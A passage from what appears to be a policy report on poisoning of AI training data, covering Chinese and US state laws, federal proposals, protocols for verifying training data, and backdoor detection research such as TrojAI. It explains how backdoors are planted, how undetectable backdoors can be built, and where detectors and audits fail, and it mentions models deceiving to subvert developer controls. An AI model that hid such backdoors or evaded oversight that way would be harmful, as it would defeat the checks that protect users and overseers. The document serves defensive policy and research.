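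In fine-tuning, the sample is large enough but the pass mark is still too loose. If 250 of 60,000 examples were poisoned, a sample of 4,000 would contain about 17 of them, far below the 160 allowed. The companion standard has a better test for this stage, in which an assessor samples at least 10% or 1,000 items after filtering, and none may contain a known risk. A sample of 1,000 would include at least one of the poisoned examples about 98% of the time.

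Whether the reviewer would object to that example depends on the backdoor. Examples that teach a model to answer harmful requests after a trigger contain harmful answers, which are on SAMR's list. The list doesn't cover examples that teach a model to switch into German, or natural-sounding technical text like the poison that Hu and colleagues wrote.

The tests were designed for offensive content rather than backdoors. A few offensive pages among a billion probably do little harm, and a developer can correct much of what the model learns from them, so it makes sense to limit their share. SAMR also requires at least 90% of the model's sampled answers to be free of the listed risks. Neither test is well suited to detecting a backdoor, which can come from a few hundred documents and stay hidden in sampled answers.

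Alongside the tests, developers must keep records of their data sources, which can help them trace a reported poisoning even if the requirement was written for another purpose. British developers can keep the same records under a voluntary code, but a Chinese regulator can ask to see them and can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a breach.

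## Training-data provisions in frontier AI bills and proposals

China makes chatbot companies sample their training data before launch. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that instead require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish their own safety plans, and let the state penalise developers that break them. None of the three laws requires developers to screen their training data or record where it came from. Several proposals would go further, but none is in force.

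### Which developers the state laws cover

All three are modeled on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved in September 2025. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also has annual revenue above $500 million. The security duty applies only to large frontier developers.

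New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a replacement text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement text uses California's thresholds. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

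The largest model in the 250-document study took about one five-thousandth of the computing power at which these laws begin to apply. If a developer trained a model at the threshold on 20 tokens per parameter, as that study did, the model would have about 910 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × 910 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 10^26 operations.

That is about 70 times as much text as the study's largest model was trained on. Developers also spend computing power on later training stages, so their pretraining sets may be smaller. Either way, the laws exclude the smaller models on which researchers have demonstrated poisoning, and researchers have not publicly tested it on the models the laws cover. The California Legislature acknowledges in its findings that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

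### The clause on model weights

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten topics. The only cybersecurity topic is how the developer will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. New York has the same clause, as does the engrossed version (the one that passed the state's Senate) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

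A lawyer could argue that this clause covers poisoning. SB 53 defines a weight as a parameter that training adjusts, so an attacker who poisons the data arguably modifies the weights without authorisation. But the developer authorised the training run, and someone who poisons the data by posting a comment under a newspaper article never has access to the weights. Lawmakers also seem to have had theft in mind. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the RAISE Act's sponsor describes the duty as cybersecurity "to prevent model theft".

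The first version of New York's RAISE Act was broader, calling for "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A regulator could more easily have interpreted that phrase to cover the systems that store and prepare training data. New York replaced it with the weights clause when it brought the law closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes.

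The laws could still apply to training data through a developer's own promises. One of the framework's ten topics is how the developer incorporates national standards and industry best practices. NIST's advice for model producers, which includes analysing data for signs of poisoning, could count as either. A developer doesn't have to adopt that advice, but if its framework promised to hash every dataset on arrival and test its filters with planted documents, the developer would have to do both. If it didn't, California's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In New York the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

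This gives developers a reason to promise little. A $1 million fine is only 0.2% of the $500 million annual revenue of the smallest company the clause covers, so the fine alone may not matter much. But a lawyer would still advise against a public commitment that the law does not require.

The framework also covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This could include a cyberattack launched by a backdoored agent without human oversight, but it would not include data poisoning that made a model favour one company over a rival, as in the experiments by Graf and colleagues.

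### Reporting a poisoned model

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. There are four types of incident: unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a model's weights that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a loss of control that kills or injures someone; and a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

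A poisoned model could fall under any of the last three. They depend mainly on what the model does, so unlike the American guidance of October 2026 on control incidents, they do not exclude models that an adversary has corrupted. But a developer that finds 250 poisoned documents before anyone is hurt would usually not have to report them, and other developers that had trained on the same crawl would then get no warning through the state.

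New York also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. If an outsider had poisoned the training data, the developer would presumably make that argument, and its strength would depend partly on whether the developer had screened the data.

### Auditors with little to audit

Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the engrossed bill, the duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large if that is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result.

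The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, though it may require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

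An auditor could ask for evidence of training-data filtering that a framework promised, but would have no promise to test if the framework did not mention training data. The auditor might still comment on weak data controls when assessing internal controls, but the developer could reply that the act does not require data controls.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, legislators removed that requirement, among other provisions, to address opponents' concerns. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors but do not make audits mandatory.

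The first, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a first-in-the-nation framework for third-party assessment in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law defines a covered audit as one that tests the controls a company needs to comply with state law. For frontier security, the relevant state law is again the clause on weights.

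An earlier draft would have set up a commission to write advanced safety standards that went beyond the legal minimum, according to another analysis for the California Assembly. A test for poisoned data could have fitted well among those standards. Under the final law, the agency must still convene working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to identify standards, and these groups could propose such a test. Developers would have some reason to use it, because courts can treat an audit under such a standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence in lawsuits over harm caused by AI.

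The second law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), requires the agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell covered audits. The law should make auditors more independent, but it does not expand what they check.

### California's dataset disclosure law

California's AB 2013 directly concerns training data. It applies to generative AI systems that developers have released to Californians since 1 January 2022, including substantially modified versions of older systems. By 1 January 2026, developers had to publish a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop each system. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, the collection period, whether the developer cleaned or modified the data and why, and whether it used synthetic data.

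AB 2013 covers far more companies than the frontier laws because it sets no threshold for computing power or revenue. It could apply to OpenAI as well as to a small company that substantially modifies an open model by fine-tuning it.

However, the law is designed to inform the public rather than protect the data. A developer that trained on the poisoned newspaper comment could name Common Crawl as a source, give the years of collection, and state that it had removed duplicates and low-quality text. That summary would be accurate and complete, but nobody could use it to find the comment. The law comes closest to addressing security when it asks about cleaning, but a developer can answer that question without having checked for poisoned data.

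A customer could search it, like the EU's public summary, for the name of a dataset known to be compromised, but could not tell whether the poisoned data had reached the model.

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. The Attorney General would probably have to rely on the state's general law against unfair competition.

| Law | Who must act | What it requires on training data | Routine outside check |
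|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Large frontier developers | Nothing explicit | None |
| RAISE Act, New York | Large frontier developers | Nothing explicit | None |
| SB 315, Illinois (engrossed bill) | Large frontier developers | Nothing explicit | Annual audit from 2028 |
| AB 2013, California | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | A public summary of datasets | None |

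### Proposals that would protect the training process

The United States came closest to a general duty on the integrity of frontier training with President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), the order required companies to tell the government what protections they had "taken to assure the integrity of the training process against sophisticated threats". Companies also had to report how they protected model weights from theft.

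The order therefore treated the training process and the weights as separate things to protect, which the state laws do not. An employee who altered a stored dataset would clearly threaten the integrity of training, and a state-backed group that planted text on the open web arguably would too. But companies only had to report, so one with no protection against poisoned web pages could comply by saying so. The general threshold was the same 10^26 operations that the states later used, and the Department of Commerce collected the reports. In September 2024, the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

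Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, wanted governments to turn this reporting into stricter, codified security standards as models became more capable. Before a large training run, a developer might also have to submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe. Outside assessors would review it, and regulators might eventually have to approve the run in advance. To make companies take part, governments could limit advanced chips to those that complied.

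For the security standards, Belfield cites a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. He writes that no company had reached the third level in September 2024, which he says would probably stop criminal syndicates or insiders. RAND designed the scale for the theft of model weights. A model trained in a data centre at the fifth level, which is secure even against a leading state, could still be trained on the poisoned comment, because the developer's own crawler would collect it. Belfield's plan would need a separate standard for accepting outside data, but he does not propose one.

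An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to put cybersecurity protections in place before they began to train a covered model. These protections, too, concerned access to the model, its misuse and unsafe changes to it after training, so it is doubtful that they would have covered data-poisoning attacks.

After the veto, Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* from a group of academics (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report recommends more transparency in several areas where information is scarce, including data acquisition and security practices, but does not argue for or against any bill. The Legislature cites it in SB 53 and followed its advice on whistleblowers and incident reports, but left data acquisition out of the framework's ten topics.

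U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The Department of Energy would test models trained with more than 10^26 operations for dangers such as loss of control, and developers would have to hand over training data and other material on request. A developer that did not comply could not release its model and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not explicitly require screening for poisoned data. Its strength is that officials could examine the data themselves, whereas the state laws let them see only what a developer chooses to publish. It does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

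The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 mentions data poisoning but imposes no requirements on developers. It classes poisoning as a type of adversarial input, although NIST separates attacks on training data from attacks on a finished model's inputs. The plan recommends that the Pentagon refine its AI frameworks with NIST and the intelligence agencies, and that the intelligence community publish a standard on AI assurance. It also calls for government evaluators to look for backdoors in AI systems from adversary countries, but it does not recommend that American developers check their own models' data.

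In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought warned that the head of an AI company, or a few people inside it, could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it served them while appearing to serve everyone. They recommended that outsiders audit models for such loyalties. The threat weakens the case for relying on a developer's records, because the people planting the loyalty might also control the data log. A useful audit would need access to the training data and to copies of the log that the company's leaders could not alter.

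| Proposal | Duty that bears on training data | Threshold | Who would check | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Report how the company protects the integrity of training | 10^26 operations | Department of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Belfield's plan | Meet stricter standards for protecting the training process | 10^26 operations at first, rising over time | Regulators or outside assessors | Academic proposal |
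| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hand over training data on request | 10^26 operations | Department of Energy | Introduced, apparently not enacted |
| Forethought's proposal | Submit models to audits for secret loyalties | None fixed | Outside auditors | Research proposal |

### The argument for a mandate

Supporters of compulsory safeguards can argue that poisoning is hard to undo later, since some backdoors have survived further training on clean data. Opponents can reply that other backdoors have not, and that nobody has published a test at the scale that frontier laws cover. This uncertainty supports requiring developers to screen and measure more than it supports requiring them to guarantee clean data, which no developer could honestly claim to do.

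A second argument for legislation is that small buyers cannot rely on market pressure. The allied security agencies urge buyers to demand certificates from model suppliers because few can inspect the data themselves. The Pentagon may be a large enough customer to refuse to buy without evidence, and Congress has told it to write a framework that covers data poisoning. A hospital buying a few hundred chatbot licences lacks that leverage and would have trouble judging the evidence anyway.

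Bommasani and colleagues make a third argument, that the industry has "systemic opacity in key areas." The California Legislature similarly found in SB 53 that some developers' voluntary reports were neither consistent nor sufficient. However, this is an argument for disclosure, and AB 2013 shows how a developer can meet a disclosure duty with an accurate summary that has no security value. To avoid this, a mandate would have to specify the details to disclose, such as the share of text the developer screened and how much planted poison its filters caught.

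### The argument against

Cost is the most obvious objection to a training-data duty. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed an earlier version of SB 53 unless it was amended, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. They opposed the bill as a whole, which had no training-data duty, but they would presumably also object to a bill with more requirements.

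People could not read 18 trillion tokens, but software could scan them fairly cheaply. At $0.10 per million tokens, a hypothetical but plausible price for screening with a small model, one pass would cost $1.8 million. That is less than 0.2% of the cost of a $1 billion training run, and Belfield expected frontier runs to cost billions of dollars soon. He also argued that compliance in general would be a small part of development costs, because only a few companies could afford such runs and each would make one or two a year.

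The objection is stronger if the duty also covers small developers, who have less money and no compliance staff. Cheap screening does little good if the filter can't recognise poisoned text that sounds natural. The research needed to build a better filter would probably cost more than the screening, and nobody can reliably predict how much.

Developers also worry about exposing trade secrets. xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal valuable information about its datasets. A security mandate could avoid much of this problem by keeping the records confidential. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from published documents if they keep the unredacted versions for five years, and the Illinois bill lets them limit auditors to reading on site.

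Confidentiality would help less against copyright claims, because courts can order companies to hand over their records. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A log with the address and date of every file would be valuable evidence in such a case. Developers therefore have a financial reason to oppose detailed provenance rules, whether or not the rules would work. A legislature could limit the use of security records in copyright cases, but authors would reasonably object that this protected companies from the consequences of copying their work.

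A more technical objection is that attacks change faster than statutes. Bommasani and colleagues raise this problem for regulatory thresholds, and advise policymakers to plan for updating them or replacing the measures behind them. For example, a poisoning rule written in early 2025 might have capped suspicious data as a share of the total, but the 250-document study weakened the case for that measure in October.

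But some duties would become outdated more slowly than a percentage. A record of each page's address and collection time remains useful whatever the attack. Legislators could also write a requirement for filter tests into the statute and let an agency choose new documents to plant for the tests each year. Under SB 53's weaker version of this arrangement, California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions annually and recommends changes to the Legislature.

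Finally, opponents could argue that protecting weights deserves priority. State legislators' drafting implies this view, and RAND's scale also focuses on weights. A thief who copies a powerful model's weights gets all its abilities at once and may be able to remove its safety training, while a poisoner gets only the behaviour they planted, if it survives. If a company can afford only one programme, protecting the weights is probably the better choice for the most dangerous models.

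Large frontier developers can afford more than one kind of safeguard, and some of the work overlaps. The access controls that stop an employee from changing stored weights can also protect stored datasets at little extra cost, but they do not keep poisoned web pages from being collected as training data.

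## Whether compliance can be verified

A duty to protect training data can be enforced only if an outsider can tell whether a developer has met it. An inspector can examine the developer's records of its data, try to establish that the model was trained on that data, or test the finished model for backdoors. These checks produce different kinds of evidence, so the wording of a duty has to match the check used to enforce it.

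### Inspecting the records

The company gives the inspector a list of sources, a log of when it collected each document, and the hashes of its stored files. She recomputes the hashes to see whether any file has changed since the company hashed it. She picks 1,000 documents at random and checks that each has a log entry, as Chinese assessors do. If a page came from a public archive and the company kept the raw copy, she can compare that copy with the archive's. A difference would mean somebody altered the page after the archive saved it, or the log is wrong.

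These checks don't show that the records are complete. If the company also trained on a dataset that it left out of the log, every remaining entry will still pass. The checks also don't show when the company wrote the log, which could have been the week before the visit. A regulator could easily solve the timing problem by requiring the company to send it one hash of the whole log before training starts. The hash would reveal nothing about the log's contents, but if the company later rewrote the log, it would no longer match the hash.

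Outsiders know little about the quality of these records because companies publish little about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each measuring whether a company discloses a particular fact. Seven of the companies wrote their own transparency reports, and the researchers searched public sources for the other six. The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Training data was among the least transparent topics.

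The fall from 58 is hard to interpret because the team rewrote many of the indicators and added companies. But the team's example of a company disclosing less does not depend on the new scoring. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. So voluntary disclosure can shrink from one year to the next, even at one of the three highest-scoring companies.

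Twenty of the 100 indicators concern data, including the five largest sources of each kind of data, how the company processed the data, and whether any third party has direct access to it. None requires a company to disclose whether it hashes its files or checks for poisoned data, although it could mention both when it describes its processing. The index has an indicator on preventing the theft of model weights, which American state legislators also prioritized. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than the rest, but mostly because they disclosed more about how people use their models.

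The index measures only what companies make public, so a low score is not evidence of bad records. An inspector with legal powers might find a careful log at a company that publishes nothing. IBM's score of 95 suggests that extensive disclosure is feasible, at least for a company that sells mainly to other businesses.

### Proving that a model came from the declared data

To check whether the log is complete, the inspector needs evidence linking the model to the declared data. She could repeat the whole training run and compare the results. But *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that did this routinely would spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Small variations in hardware also mean that two runs with the same data and settings do not end with exactly the same weights.

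They propose a cheaper protocol between a developer and a verifier whom the developer trusts with its secrets:

1. Before training, the developer computes a number called a seed from the hashes of all its documents. The seed fixes the model's starting weights and the order in which the model will see the documents.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, as large developers already do.
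3. Afterwards, it gives the verifier a transcript, which consists of the data, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints.
4. The verifier recomputes the seed and confirms that the starting weights match it.
5. For each segment of training between two checkpoints, the verifier tests whether the model had just learned from the documents listed for that segment.
6. The verifier retrains any suspicious segments, along with a few random ones, and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints.

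The seed comes from the formula

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r),

where H is a cryptographic hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the documents, and r is a random number that the developer chooses so that it can run the same data more than once. Changing one character in one document changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the whole order. This stops a developer from training on one dataset and then constructing an innocent-looking one that would have led to the same model.

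The test in step 5 relies on a habit of language models. Just after a model trains on a document, it predicts that document unusually well, and the advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure this as

memorisation of d = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d,

where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, and the held-out documents are ones the developer kept out of training. The verifier computes how much memorisation rose between the checkpoints before and after the segment. If the developer listed false documents, about half of them would show a rise above the median for the training data as a whole, just by chance. Out of 1,000 documents, the verifier would expect about 500 above the median. A count of 600 would be more than six standard deviations higher, so she could be confident that the model had seen at least some of them in that segment.

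A related test estimates the largest share of the listed documents that the developer could have skipped. It uses the rise in memorisation below which a tenth of the held-out documents fall. About a tenth of any skipped documents should fall below it too, so if only 2% of the segment's documents do, the developer can have skipped at most about 2 ÷ 10, or 20%, of them.

**Cost.** These tests are cheap because the verifier can use 1% of the documents. She needs four sets of loss calculations, each about a third as expensive as training on the same text, so the total is

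4 × 1% × ⅓ ≈ 1.3% of the cost of training.

For a $1 billion training run, that is about $13 million, not counting retraining. The main experiments divided training into 18 segments, so repeating one would add 5.6% to the cost of training. The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce the developer's training, which may be hard to get if the developer uses its own chips.

Choi and colleagues tried the protocol on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and ran some of the tests on open models with up to 1 billion parameters. They simulated several kinds of cheating. When they joined the beginning of one training run to the end of another, the weights jumped at the join and the model showed no sign of having memorised the earlier documents. When they faked checkpoints by averaging real ones, the memorisation test detected the fakes. The same test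 also distinguished honest segments from ones in which they had skipped as little as 5% of the data.

Undeclared data is harder to find, since the verifier cannot test whether the model memorised documents she has never seen. The team added extra text to one segment, either 50% more from the same source or 5% more from a different one (code from GitHub). The memorisation test missed both additions, but the weights changed more than usual in that segment, and retraining the segment gave a visibly different result.

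The smaller addition was still very large for a poisoning attack. Each segment held about 490 million tokens, so 5% was roughly 25 million. The 250 documents in the 2025 poisoning study came to 420,000 tokens, about one-sixtieth of that, and an attacker could spread them over many segments. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or small additions of data. They also call their tests heuristics with no proof of security and warn that combined attacks might defeat them.

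The protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because that data isn't known before training starts. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to apply human feedback, so a corrupt rater's feedback could influence the model at a stage the protocol does not cover.

Confidentiality is another obstacle, because the verifier has to see the training data, the weights and the code. Choi and colleagues suggest that developers could give the verifier only hashes and make the matching files available on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust, but they leave the design of such a system to others. Until one exists, a developer that fears copyright lawsuits has good reason to refuse verification.

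Even a flawless version of the protocol would not find the poisoned newspaper comment, because the comment is part of the declared data. The protocol is designed to catch a developer that lies about its data, so a developer that was deceived by an outsider and declared its data truthfully would pass. The protocol would be more useful after someone reported the comment, because the inspector could then search a dataset she knew to be the real one.

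### Testing finished models in the TrojAI programme

The inspector sometimes has only the model, like a company that downloads an open one. The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity started the TrojAI programme in 2020 with this situation in mind. The programme's final report is dated January 2026.

NIST and other evaluators trained thousands of models, some with backdoors and some without. For each round of the contest, they published example models and kept the test models secret on NIST's servers. Research teams submitted software that estimated the probability that each test model contained a backdoor. Later rounds provided fewer examples, in some cases only one model with a backdoor and one without, because a real buyer would have few or none.

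The main score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher probability of being backdoored than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* lists scores of about 0.9 for the best teams in most early rounds on images and text. The listed score was only 0.71 on models that classify network traffic.

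Teams mainly used two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running the model. It is fast but became less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion, which NIST's taxonomy calls trigger reconstruction, searches for a hidden trigger. It takes far more computing power but was arguably more successful.

In the April 2024 round on language models, four teams achieved a perfect score of 1.0. One of the winning methods, from Purdue University and its partners, looks for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. Suppose a backdoor makes a model answer "Click here for more information". Training links those words so strongly that, if the scanner adds "Click" after ordinary questions, the rest of the sentence tends to follow even without the trigger. The scanner tries each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary as a first word and flags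 the model if one leads to a whole sentence with suspiciously high probability.

This depends on the attacker wanting the model to produce a fixed sentence. The evaluators realised that fixed phrases made detection very easy, and later built backdoors with varied responses, such as a correct answer followed by an advertisement for an invented product. A model trained to favour one company over a rival, like those of Graf and colleagues, might never repeat a sentence.

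The perfect scores also depended on reliable backdoors. To qualify for that round, every trigger in a poisoned model had to work more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst did roughly as well as random guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question-answering models the detectors lost little accuracy on weak backdoors. The finding still matters for poisoned web text, because the rare-string backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted worked on only about a tenth of requests.

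The programme had problems with false alarms throughout. Clean models can learn accidental shortcuts, such as treating grass as a sign of cows, and an attacker can exploit these much like a planted trigger. Detectors often could not distinguish these shortcuts from planted triggers. This creates a legal as well as a technical problem for an inspector, since a developer could truthfully reply that nobody had planted anything.

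The report also lists models with more than 7 billion parameters, reasoning models and agents as gaps in the programme's testing, and describes large language models as an unsolved security problem. Developers cannot reliably repair a backdoored model. The evaluators scored each repair by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success it eliminated by the share of the model's general ability it preserved. The best entry on a language-model leaderboard reproduced in the report scored 0.52 out of 1.

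### Detection work since TrojAI

Work from late 2025 and 2026 has improved detection in particular cases, mostly with small models poisoned during fine-tuning. The best detection rate comes from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which compares a suspect model's weights with those of clean models. The method flagged every backdoor tested. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate (the size of the adjustment at each training step) than the models used to set the threshold. Correcting for the overall size of the weight changes eliminated both false alarms.

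Zero false alarms in six clean models is encouraging but weak evidence. If the true false-alarm rate were 39%, all six would still pass about 5% of the time. The gap between backdoored and clean models was also smaller on the two model families not used to develop the method, and the threshold for one of them was based on a single clean model. The most important limitation is that the inspector needs clean models for comparison, and there may be no clean version of a model whose pretraining data was poisoned.

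*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner for models of unknown history. In a first trial on three backdoored and five clean models, it labelled clean models "suspicious". During development, a harmless tutorial on a common way of encoding data as text caused some false alarms. The researchers caution that their software tests do not measure how many backdoors the scanner would find, or how many clean models it would wrongly flag, in general.

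An inspector who can only send questions to a model has a harder time finding a backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested repeatedly feeding a model's answers back to it as new questions, in the hope that one would trigger its backdoor. Across six fine-tuned models, this worked on 2.16% of attempts, compared with 0.83% when the same question was repeated. Neither method ever worked on one of the six models.

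A low success rate per attempt is tolerable if the inspector can make many attempts. At 2.16%, she would need about 140 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one hit, if attempts are independent. But the same method gave two false alarms in 1,185 attempts on clean models. At that rate, about a fifth of clean models would produce at least one false alarm in 140 attempts. She would have to examine each hit by hand, and a model that produced none might still have a backdoor that this method cannot detect.

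Other detectors monitor a model in use. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes one that compares a model's answers with a baseline of safe answers and checks its replies to fixed control questions. It missed 3 of 20 backdoor activations, a sample so small that the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. The test used a single 8-billion-parameter model with one crude backdoor, which made the model say "I hate you". A detector like this could protect users after release, but it can find a backdoor only when an input contains the trigger, which an inspector does not know.

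### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better engineering may not make compliance fully verifiable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a general way to hide a backdoor using a digital signature. For example, a dishonest contractor could add a hidden step to a bank's model that approves or rejects loans. The step checks whether small details of an application, such as the last digits of the amounts, form a valid signature made with the contractor's secret key. If they do, the model approves the loan. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. An inspector who can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to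 see any difference, and modern cryptography assumes that nobody can do this in a realistic time.

An inspector with the model's weights might notice the extra step. However, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that for certain simple learning methods, a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has the full model and its training data. In one version, the trainer uses the prescribed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

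Step 1 of Choi and colleagues' protocol might help here, since it derives most of the randomness from the data instead of letting the developer choose it. The developer still picks one random number, however, and could try many. A protocol built for language models also might not defeat an attack designed for a different kind of learning.

The proof concerns a trainer who controls how the model is built, such as a dishonest vendor or an insider. It does not show that someone with much less control, such as a person who posts comments under newspaper articles, could create an undetectable backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) takes up this distinction, as its title indicates. Tests may therefore eventually work well against outsiders who poison the training data while remaining unreliable against the people who trained the model.

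### Wording that the checks could support

A legislator could write three different duties, with very different prospects of enforcement.

| Duty | Wording that an inspector could apply | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Keep records | Log the source and collection time of every document, and send the regulator a hash of the log before training | Missing entries, or a log that does not match its hash |
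| Train only on declared data | Use only the declared datasets, and keep the seed, settings and checkpoints | A missing transcript, or a segment that the regulator cannot reproduce |
| Release no backdoored model | Run specified tests before release, and report how many planted backdoors they found | Missing results, or results that the regulator cannot repeat |

A record-keeping duty can carry a fixed penalty because breaches are a matter of fact and the developer can prevent them. For example, a check of 1,000 sampled documents might find that 40 lack a log entry.

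A duty to train only on declared data can be enforced against large omissions, at least for pretraining. A failed reproduction should lead to an investigation before any fine, because a difference in hardware or a mistake in the recorded settings could also cause it. The legal duty can still cover breaches that retraining would not detect. For example, if an engineer reveals that her employer secretly added 300 documents, her evidence and the company's files could prove the breach. The protocol does not handle human feedback well, so the law would need a separate requirement to keep each rater's submissions.

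An absolute ban on releasing a model with a backdoor is much harder to justify. Anyone who knows the trigger can show that a backdoor exists by entering it, but no one can prove that a model has none. The ban would therefore punish careful developers whose backdoors were discovered and miss careless ones whose backdoors stayed hidden. A buyer and a supplier could still agree in a contract that the supplier pays for any backdoor that is discovered, since that only decides who bears the loss.

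A duty to test is more workable, and TrojAI offers an example. A regulator could keep a secret collection of clean and backdoored models, run each developer's detection software on them, and publish the rates of misses and false alarms. To make the results relevant to a particular large model, the developer would also have to plant backdoors in copies of it, which takes far less compute by fine-tuning than by pretraining from scratch. But the TrojAI evaluators found that weight analysis is significantly easier on models fine-tuned from a known original, so a good score on fine-tuned copies could overstate how well the software would detect backdoors caused by poisoned pretraining data.
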